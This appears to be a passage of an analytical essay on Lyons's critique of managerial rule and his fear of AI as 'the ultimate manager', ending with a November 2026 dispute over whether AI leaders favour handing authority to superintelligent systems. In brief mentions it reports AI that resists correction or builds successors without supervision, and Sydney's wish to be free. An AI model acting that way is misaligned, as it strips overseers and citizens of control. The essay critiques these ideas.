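Lyons told a conservative conference in Brussels in April 2024 that "voting harder" would not be enough, because officials co-opt or isolate conservative politicians. In the speech, published in The Upheaval as *The Right’s Future Must be Parallel, and Counter-Revolutionary*, he said the right should build a "parallel state" of schools, charities and local associations, with help from an organised "vanguard", until people trust it more than they trust the government.

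One of his models was the underground universities and magazines of Czech dissidents, and another was the RSS, the Hindu nationalist volunteer organisation behind India's ruling party, the BJP. He also cited the Civic Circles that Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, set up in Hungary, and said the party had been winning landslides ever since. But Fidesz lost the next election, in 2006, and won in 2010 after a leaked recording in which the Socialist prime minister admitted lying about the economy, and a financial crisis. The circles probably helped, but they were not enough until the party's opponents failed.

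By February 2025 Donald Trump was back in office, and Lyons had much more faith in politics from above. His essay "American Strong Gods", reprinted by China Heritage, takes its title from the religious conservative R.R. Reno, who uses "strong gods" to mean the loves and loyalties that hold a society together, such as faith, family and nation. Lyons thinks the leaders of the postwar West banished them for fear of another Hitler, and that populism is bringing them back. He praises Trump for closing the borders, putting American interests ahead of international rules, and asserting the president's "direct, personal control" over the bureaucracy. In his *New York Times* essay that June, quoted in Beyond Labels' *What is the core ideology of populism in the US?* (2025), he described "evicting swaths of the managerial class" as the way to break the left's structural power.

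Lyons admits that strong gods are dangerous and that strife and war may follow, but he says "we no longer have much of a choice" because their return has become inevitable. It is odd to call a recovery of human agency inevitable. Tocqueville raised another objection to relying on elections. He wrote that citizens of a mild despotism leave their dependence just long enough to choose their master, and then go back to it. A president who commands every agency may make the agencies obey the choice voters make every four years, but a parent who wants a say in how a school is run still has to ask an official.

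In Ottawa, three months after "American Strong Gods", Lyons called the political battle important but said there was a "much deeper war" to fight. He argued that modern people are afraid of everything because they no longer believe in an immortal soul or in any glory worth a risk. In his view, they must recover their souls first, and courage will follow. He doesn't say how a frightened and isolated person would begin. People mostly learn courage and faith from families, congregations and friends, and Lyons thinks managers have spent a century dissolving those ties. The Brussels plan at least offers a way to rebuild them, and it is the closest of his proposals to the voluntary associations Tocqueville favoured.

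Lyons himself chose to join the State Department, and announced this to his readers under the heading "I'm going in". UnHerd reported that he called the coming years "the last remaining opportunity to save the American nation and the Western world", and said action was now needed as well as criticism. He added that he still saw himself as a writer and "certainly not as a bureaucratic insider".

### Other ways out

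Ellul had also tried government, serving briefly in the city administration of Bordeaux after the liberation of France. He came away convinced that elected politicians mostly signed what their officials had prepared. His later theory explains why. A mayor wants clean water at a price the city can afford. Only the engineers know which methods will supply it, so they rank the options for him, and if he overrules them and the water is dirty, he takes the blame. Elwell's *Technique and Control* (2026) concludes from this argument that elections and constitutions survive, but politicians have little to do except keep the organisations running. Replacing the officials, as Lyons wants, would not change this, because their successors would need the same knowledge.

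In *The Technological Society*, Ellul wrote of the coming technical world, "It is vanity to pretend it can be checked or guided." He was equally scornful of philosophers who hoped to master technique with "an additional quantity of soul", which is close to what Lyons proposed in Ottawa. Yet he did not advise giving up. A passage from *The Political Illusion*, reprinted in The Ellul Forum (2006), calls for associations "totally independent of the state, yet capable of opposing it", which would refuse even the state's gifts. This resembles what Lyons said in Brussels, except that Lyons wants his parallel institutions to win power, and Ellul would have expected them to become another administration once they did.

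Mumford was more hopeful because he thought the megamachine depended on obedience. Its working parts were people, so it would stop when enough of them refused to obey, and they would refuse once they no longer believed it was irresistible. At the end of *The Pentagon of Power* (1970), he wrote that the gates of the technocratic prison would open as soon as people chose to walk out. But the first to leave lose the most. If a clerk resigns alone, she loses her salary and the office hires someone else.

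Kingsnorth distrusts any plan to overturn the system. At a London event that UnHerd (2023) reported, he said that people who try to change the world without changing themselves get "Bolshevism". He advised them to work on the spirit first and to live as simply and as close to nature as they can. This advice avoids the danger that worries critics of Lyons, since giving up a smartphone doesn't give anyone power over others, but people who do so may no longer be able to park their cars or reach their banks.

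Refusal seems to last longest where a whole community shares the burden. The Amish, several hundred thousand Christians in North America, decide district by district which devices to allow, and some keep a telephone in a shed so that it won't interrupt family life. They have also needed help from the state. Congress exempted self-employed Amish from Social Security in 1965, and in 1972 the Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Lyons says that under managerialism every such exception is seen as an obstacle to progress, but Congress and the Court granted these two.

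### Is the outcome already fixed?

Critics have long accused Ellul of technological determinism, the view that technology decides how a society develops. According to The New Atlantis, the Jesuit scholar Walter Ong agreed with much of Ellul's paper at the 1962 Santa Barbara conference but said that Ellul made technology "a Frankenstein's monster". Truth and Power's *Jacques Ellul on politics in the age of advanced technology* also finds economic determinism in his thought, and quotes his remark that it is a "grave illusion" to think voters can control economic technique. Ellul did not accept the label, and said in a foreword for American readers that he was describing what would happen if people gave up their responsibilities.

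Lyons is less exposed to the charge because he blames a class with interests and beliefs. But he writes that managers "will not be able to resist" new tools of control, and that claim is open to the same charge if it means that having a tool determines how they will use it.

The record doesn't support such a strong claim. France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power, while neighbouring Germany, with the same science and similar wealth, shut its last reactors in 2023. Elwell points out that Ellul was wrong to think no state could leave radio and television in private hands, where the owners might stir people up against it. Rupert Murdoch went on to build a private media empire. Technology made some choices harder in each case, but people still made them.

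On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on local ballot measures to restrict the building of data centers, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs. CNBC counted 41 such measures in 10 states. Voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's "Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure" (November 2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's "Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects" (November 2026).

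That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the public is too timid to govern itself. The evidence is limited, because such measures usually reach a ballot only where residents have already organised, and a developer rejected by one county can apply to the next. Opponents also talked about electricity bills, water and air pollution, and they voted for regulation that local officials will have to enforce, so they resisted one part of the machine by asking for more administration. Lyons could count these voters as part of the revolt he hopes for, but he would then have to retract much of what he said about the public's cowardice.

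### Where the power goes

The votes also suggest a broader objection to Lyons, that administration can protect people's freedom as well as restrict it. In 1972 Richard Nixon's White House gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the federal tax service, a list of political opponents to investigate. Walters, whom Nixon had appointed, took it to the Treasury secretary, George Shultz, and they agreed to do nothing. Officials who thought the tax rules applied equally to everyone had protected the people on the list. Civil-service tenure lets a junior official refuse such an order with less risk to her job, and a purge removes that protection.

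Officials also answer to elected bodies, though less than textbooks suggest. Congress creates federal agencies and sets their budgets, the Senate confirms their heads, and a 1996 law lets Congress cancel a new regulation by simple majority if the president agrees. Congress cancelled 16 in 2017 and 2018, but agencies issue about 3,000 a year, so Lyons has reason to call the supervision thin. That is a reason for Congress to do more of its own work, however, and a stronger president doesn't make it do so.

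The political scientists Stephen Hanson and Jeffrey Kopstein argue in *The Assault on the State* that the attack on "unelected bureaucrats" leads to corruption and to a strongman whose associates use the state for private gain, according to a summary in UCI School of Social Sciences' *The best of books 2025* (2025). In China Heritage, Geremie Barmé places Lyons's views within the Dark Enlightenment, an anti-democratic movement whose best-known writer is the blogger Curtis Yarvin. He says the movement resembles Xi Jinping's government in favouring "elitist rule" and entrenching special interests in the name of reform.

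This is partly unfair as an account of what Lyons believes, because he said in Brussels that it was wrong to wait for "some Silicon Valley Caesar", which is close to what Yarvin recommends. But ten months later he was celebrating a president's personal control of the bureaucracy and the work of Elon Musk, the world's richest man, in dismantling it. That makes the criticism much stronger as a warning about the effects of his politics. Some on the right share the worry. Chronicles, a conservative American magazine, said it was hard to tell whether the managerial system was being "kneecapped—or upgraded". Lyons wants decisions to return to families, churches and towns, but removing them from an agency doesn't guarantee that. The changes he praised most warmly moved them to the White House.

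## Why Lyons sees AI as the ultimate manager

Lyons thinks that managers have taken power from ordinary people and that AI may be next to hold it. He said so in a three-sentence passage in Ottawa in May 2025. He claimed that "some of our elites" speak openly of replacing humanity. In his account, they would first replace self-government with rule by "the ultimate manager", an AI he pictures as a cold, all-knowing calculator, and then replace human beings altogether. He had written a little more about AI in a January 2024 essay on Silicon Valley, but it was not a regular subject in the newsletter's last months, and none of the posts he published between October 2024 and June 2025 has AI in its title.

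### The argument

The three sentences depend on the rest of the speech. Put together, the argument seems to be this:

1. Managers want everything under expert control.
2. People are the hardest thing to control because they are unpredictable, and democracy lets them direct the state.
3. Human managers have the same defect, since they have moods, favourites and careers of their own.
4. An algorithm appears to have no bias or emotion, so it looks like a better manager than any person.
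5. Managers who follow their beliefs will therefore want AI to govern.
6. The people it governs would still be unpredictable, so the same beliefs favour replacing them too.

Lyons doesn't state the third step, but without it managers would have no reason to prefer an algorithm to themselves.

Lyons says only that AI "appears" unbiased. Amazon once used ten years of CVs, most of them from men, to train a program to score job applicants. Reuters reported in 2018 that the program had learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's", and that Amazon had dropped it. Such cases don't refute Lyons's argument, which depends only on managers believing that AI is impartial.

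The last step is much weaker. A manager needs somebody to manage, and the mild despot Tocqueville feared wanted to keep his subjects in childhood rather than get rid of them. Lyons names nobody in the speech who wants to replace humanity, though such people exist. Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who later shared the Turing Award, said in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for AI to succeed them rather than resist it. But he described this as the next step in the development of the universe, a view that has little to do with a manager's wish for order.

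### Harm from an obedient AI

Lyons's argument applies even if AI never pursues unintended aims or resists correction, as many AI researchers fear it will. Suppose a city lets an AI allocate school places. It follows the council's instructions exactly, and most families get a school they like. After some years, the public meetings about admissions have stopped, and no councillor can explain why distance counts as much as it does. An engineer would find no fault in the system, but on Lyons's view the residents have lost something, because people govern themselves partly by arguing and deciding, even when they decide badly.

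The same result could come about more simply, whatever anyone believes about control. Governments have needed people to work, fight and pay taxes, which gave people bargaining power. A state that drew most of its revenue from AI companies would need its citizens less, as some oil monarchies do. Ordinary competition could bring this about even if nobody wanted it. The fear of disobedient AI would then be more serious too, because people who no longer governed themselves would be badly placed to notice an AI disobeying.

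### Why would managers build their own replacement?

Lyons's account of AI fits poorly with his managerial doom loop, which depends on managers wanting more jobs for managers. An AI that could do the work of a thousand administrators would threaten those jobs, so managers ought to be its fiercest opponents.

Lyons doesn't discuss this problem, but he could say that managers don't act as a group. A director who replaces forty supervisors with software keeps her own job and may get a bonus. One speaker in a discussion published by the Carnegie Endowment argued that the important question about automation has long been what management can use it to do, such as justify layoffs.

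Amazon is a possible example. It announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts in October 2025 and about 16,000 more in January 2026, partly to remove layers of management. Andy Jassy, its chief executive, said AI was not really the reason for the first round. The cuts are therefore evidence that senior executives can remove managers when they want to, but poor evidence that AI is already replacing managers.

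This reply preserves the prediction about AI but weakens the theory somewhat. Burnham's managers had power over owners only because production depended on them. If software can do the managing, that source of power disappears, and control may return to whoever owns the software. Lyons thinks it matters little who employs the managers, but it could matter more than anything else if the managers are AI.

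AI might also create managerial jobs, because somebody has to write the rules for using it, audit its decisions and handle complaints. We would expect this from the doom loop, but AI would then give managers more to manage instead of replacing them.

Lyons's 2024 essay suggests that most of the people building AI are not the managers he has in mind, and that some of them dislike managers as much as he does.

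### Andreessen's upward spiral

Lyons was replying to Marc Andreessen, an investor who co-founded the browser company Netscape. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) calls the combination of technology and free markets the "techno-capital machine", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Nick Land. He thinks this machine drives its own growth. A new method makes a product cheaper, so its buyers have money left over. Since people never run out of wants, entrepreneurs find new things to sell them and hire workers to make them. Some of these things are tools and ideas, which other people combine into the next method. AI would speed up the process by adding intelligence, which new ideas depend on.

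Lighting shows how powerful this can be. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that in 1800 a worker had to labour for more than five hours to buy the amount of light an ordinary bulb now gives in a little over an hour. By 1992 it took less than a second's work. No ministry planned this, and nearly everyone benefited. Andreessen also cites Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology capture only about 2 per cent of its economic value. He argues that if AI can prevent deaths from disease and car crashes, people will die because someone delayed it, which he calls a form of murder.

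Andreessen concedes that machines take away some choices by making decisions for people, but he thinks the freedom that comes with wealth more than makes up for it. A family with a washing machine has no say in how the drum turns, but it has a free afternoon. This argument works for laundry but less well for government, because a higher income can't restore a citizen's lost say over the law.

He also insists that the machine "works for us". So far it has, partly because it has depended on human workers. He relies on comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is better at everything gains by leaving some of the work to others. But the principle doesn't guarantee that the remaining work will pay enough to live on. Horses could still pull ploughs after the tractor arrived, but for most farmers their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them. The number of horses and mules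 in the United States fell from more than 20 million around 1920 to about 3 million in 1960. People, unlike horses, can own machines and vote, so how they fare depends greatly on who owns AI and who makes the rules for it.

### Lyons's two axes

In *The Rise of the Right-Wing Progressives*, Lyons complains that left-wing journalists had called the manifesto conservative or even reactionary. (Not all the press did, and *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials* (Meyer, 2023) made a criticism much closer to Lyons's own.) Lyons thinks the journalists had confused two separate disagreements. The right and the left disagree about hierarchy. The right thinks some people, acts and ideas are better than others and should rank above them, while the left puts equality first. Conservatives and progressives disagree about whether the past holds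 anything worth keeping.

If an old school selected its pupils by examination, someone on the left would object to the exam because it ranks children. A conservative on the right would defend the exam, along with the chapel and the Latin lessons. A right-wing progressive would also defend the exam, but he would happily replace the school with AI tutors if the pupils learned faster. Lyons's best-known example of a right-wing progressive is Elon Musk. Lyons says Musk bought Twitter because free speech helps people make the discoveries that will take humanity to other planets, and not to help conservatives.

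According to Lyons, a right-wing progressive wants whatever kind of state produces the most progress. That could mean low taxes and few rules, but he would accept an authoritarian government or a king if that worked better, so he isn't quite a libertarian either.

Lyons argues that Andreessen is not a conservative, since someone who expects the future always to be better has no reason to conserve anything. He also finds the manifesto inconsistent. Andreessen wants bold, ambitious people and despises Friedrich Nietzsche's "Last Man", who cares only for comfort. Lyons replies that machines produced the Last Man by making life easy, and that more machines will produce more people like him.

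The first of these points is sound, but Lyons reads the manifesto carelessly. He says it contains "not a word about religion", though Andreessen writes that material abundance "opens the space for religion". Andreessen also blames the Last Man on sixty years of demoralising ideas, and he opposes a universal basic income because he thinks people need to be useful. But he doesn't explain how they would stay useful if AI could do their work more cheaply, so Lyons's worry remains.

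Lyons acknowledges that he and Andreessen share an enemy. Andreessen attacks credentialed experts who answer to nobody, calls central planning a "doom loop", and lists Burnham among the patron saints of his movement. Lyons replies that the worst central planners of the twentieth century also worshipped progress. That is true of the Soviet Union, but it doesn't answer Andreessen's main objection to planning, which is that no central office can know what buyers and sellers know. The same objection applies to government by AI, unless a machine could gather all that knowledge.

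Lyons's longest passage on AI comes near the end of the essay. He says right-wing progressives rank people by intelligence, so if an AI became more intelligent than any human, they would have to regard it as superior and defer to its will. At the extreme, they would worship it and help it replace humanity.

That doesn't follow. A patient lets a surgeon decide how to operate, but she decides whether to have the operation, and his intelligence doesn't give him the right to overrule her. Andreessen himself writes that people will always be the masters of technology. Still, anyone who thinks clever people should have more say over the rest needs a reason not to give clever machines more say too. People can also defer to machines without believing in any hierarchy. In *Right, And Wrong*, a January 2024 post praising the essay, a blogger wrote that when he drives by GPS he arrives with no real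 sense of where he is.

The essay therefore removes much of the difficulty about managers' self-interest, because the people who build AI need not be the ones who lose their jobs to it. But it creates a political difficulty, because Lyons's ultimate manager could come from the managers' enemies, whom he counts as allies. In 2024 he wrote that this was no time to break with these allies, though he expected a split after the managers' defeat. The next year he joined an administration that Andreessen had supported.

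### Something being born

In 2023 The Free Press, an American online newspaper, printed Andreessen's case for AI one day and Kingsnorth's case against it the next. Kingsnorth also thinks of technology as a system that grows by itself, but he suspects it is coming to life. When Microsoft's chatbot, which called itself Sydney, told a journalist that it wanted to be free and alive, he had the impression "of some being struggling to be born". He cited the media theorist Marshall McLuhan's idea that electronic technology extends the human nervous system, and reported that many AI developers feel a duty to "usher" a new intelligence into the world. He concluded that the internet is the new being's nervous system and that people build its mind by pouring their own thoughts into it.

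Microsoft's chatbot Sydney is weak evidence for this, because it had learned from human writing, which includes many stories about machines that want freedom, and because the journalist had asked it about its hidden, darker self. The developers' remarks are better evidence, but only of what developers feel.

When Sayers (2025), in *Is artificial superintelligence the Antichrist?*, later asked Kingsnorth whether he really meant that a body was coming to life, he stood by the claim but called it an intuition that he wasn't trying to prove. He said he wasn't sure people could create a mind at all, and allowed that AI might be a bubble and the fuss about nothing. AI has advanced so fast since then that this now seems unlikely, although AI companies' shares could still collapse.

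In Lyons's account, AI has no inner life and doesn't need one, because people hand it their power. This makes his version easier to act on than Kingsnorth's, which treats AI as a spirit. A council, for example, can cancel a contract with a software company. Kingsnorth instead proposes a spiritual discipline, *ascesis*, the Greek word for self-denial. For him, that means no smartphone, no scanning QR codes and no using AI.

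Shafer's guest essay "Machine Antihumanism" is about surrogacy and family law, not AI, despite its title. Lyons introduced it with strong approval, but the argument is Shafer's own, and he had set out part of it in *Producing the “Global Baby”* (2023). There he explains that a child may have an egg donor in one country, a surrogate mother in another and paying parents in a third. When these people disagree, a judge has to decide whose child it is. Neither genetics nor birth settles the question, so courts often ask who intended to have the child. Shafer fears that parenthood will then depend on official recognition, which the state could withdraw, and that parents will become "provisionally accredited custodians".

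One of his own cases suggests a kinder view. A Californian couple arranged for a surrogate to carry a child conceived from donated egg and sperm, and then divorced. The husband denied that he was the father. A lower court found that the girl had no legal parents, but in 1998 the appeal court ruled that the couple were her parents because they had intended to be.

But Shafer has noticed that when legislators allow a technology as a private choice, the courts then have to adapt the law to it. A government that lets AI decide small benefit claims may likewise start to write its rules in a form that AI can apply, leaving out the discretion a human official would have used.

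### The dispute of November 2026

Lyons's claim that elites speak openly of rule by AI has more support now than when he made it. In October 2026 Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, gave a lecture at Harvard on what he called the AI industry's "silent consensus." According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said the industry had largely accepted that AI would take increasing control of companies and governing bodies. He urged his audience to reject this. OpenAI published a version of the lecture the next month as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026). *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes someone who builds AI at a large laboratory and sees no future other than rule by a superintelligence, which he hopes will be benevolent.

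On 25 November the news site Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). It reported that some employees of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. It also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February he said that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay he imagined, as one possibility, an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think people should be rewarded for. He also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

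Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reported for Newsweek that Amodei said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, saying that even if a central authority decided more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he had not addressed his previous remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argued that support for a handover was still a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing.

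In his defence, Amodei distinguishes between AI governing society and AI completing a task. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as calling the first "a terrible idea". His examples of the second were driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish. He had mixed views on these, though *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he thought greater autonomy was clearly desirable in many cases because it would save lives. He accepted that companies might have to slow or stop some uses to limit job losses, or to keep AI from building its successors with too little supervision.

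The dispute supports Lyons in one respect, because some people who build AI do expect it to rule, and some welcome the prospect. But it counts against his account of their motives. The Harvard Crimson quotes Ball as saying that they agree because they think it inevitable, not because they think it good. Others want to save lives. Neither motive is the horror of human unpredictability that Lyons describes. The head of the company at the centre of the dispute put self-determination above efficiency, as Lyons does, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". People who are not conservatives make the religious objection too. Mills quotes Wes Moore, the Democratic governor of Maryland, as saying that God gave dominion over the earth to humanity, "not to robots".

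Amodei's distinction is useful, but it may not hold, because Lyons's managers also started with tasks and ended up making the decisions. An AI that assesses one claim for sick pay is completing a task. If it assesses every claim, and ministers rely on it to estimate the cost of each rule change, it is doing much of the work of governing, even though parliament still votes. The work would remain a task if officials could understand the system's reasons, change its instructions and take the work back, which they can do only if some of them still know how to do it.

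Mills notes that in November 2024 Amodei predicted that AI systems would lead scientific research and be "ordering humans" around in the laboratory. This case is hard to classify as either a task or management, because research is a task but an AI that gives people orders is plainly a manager.
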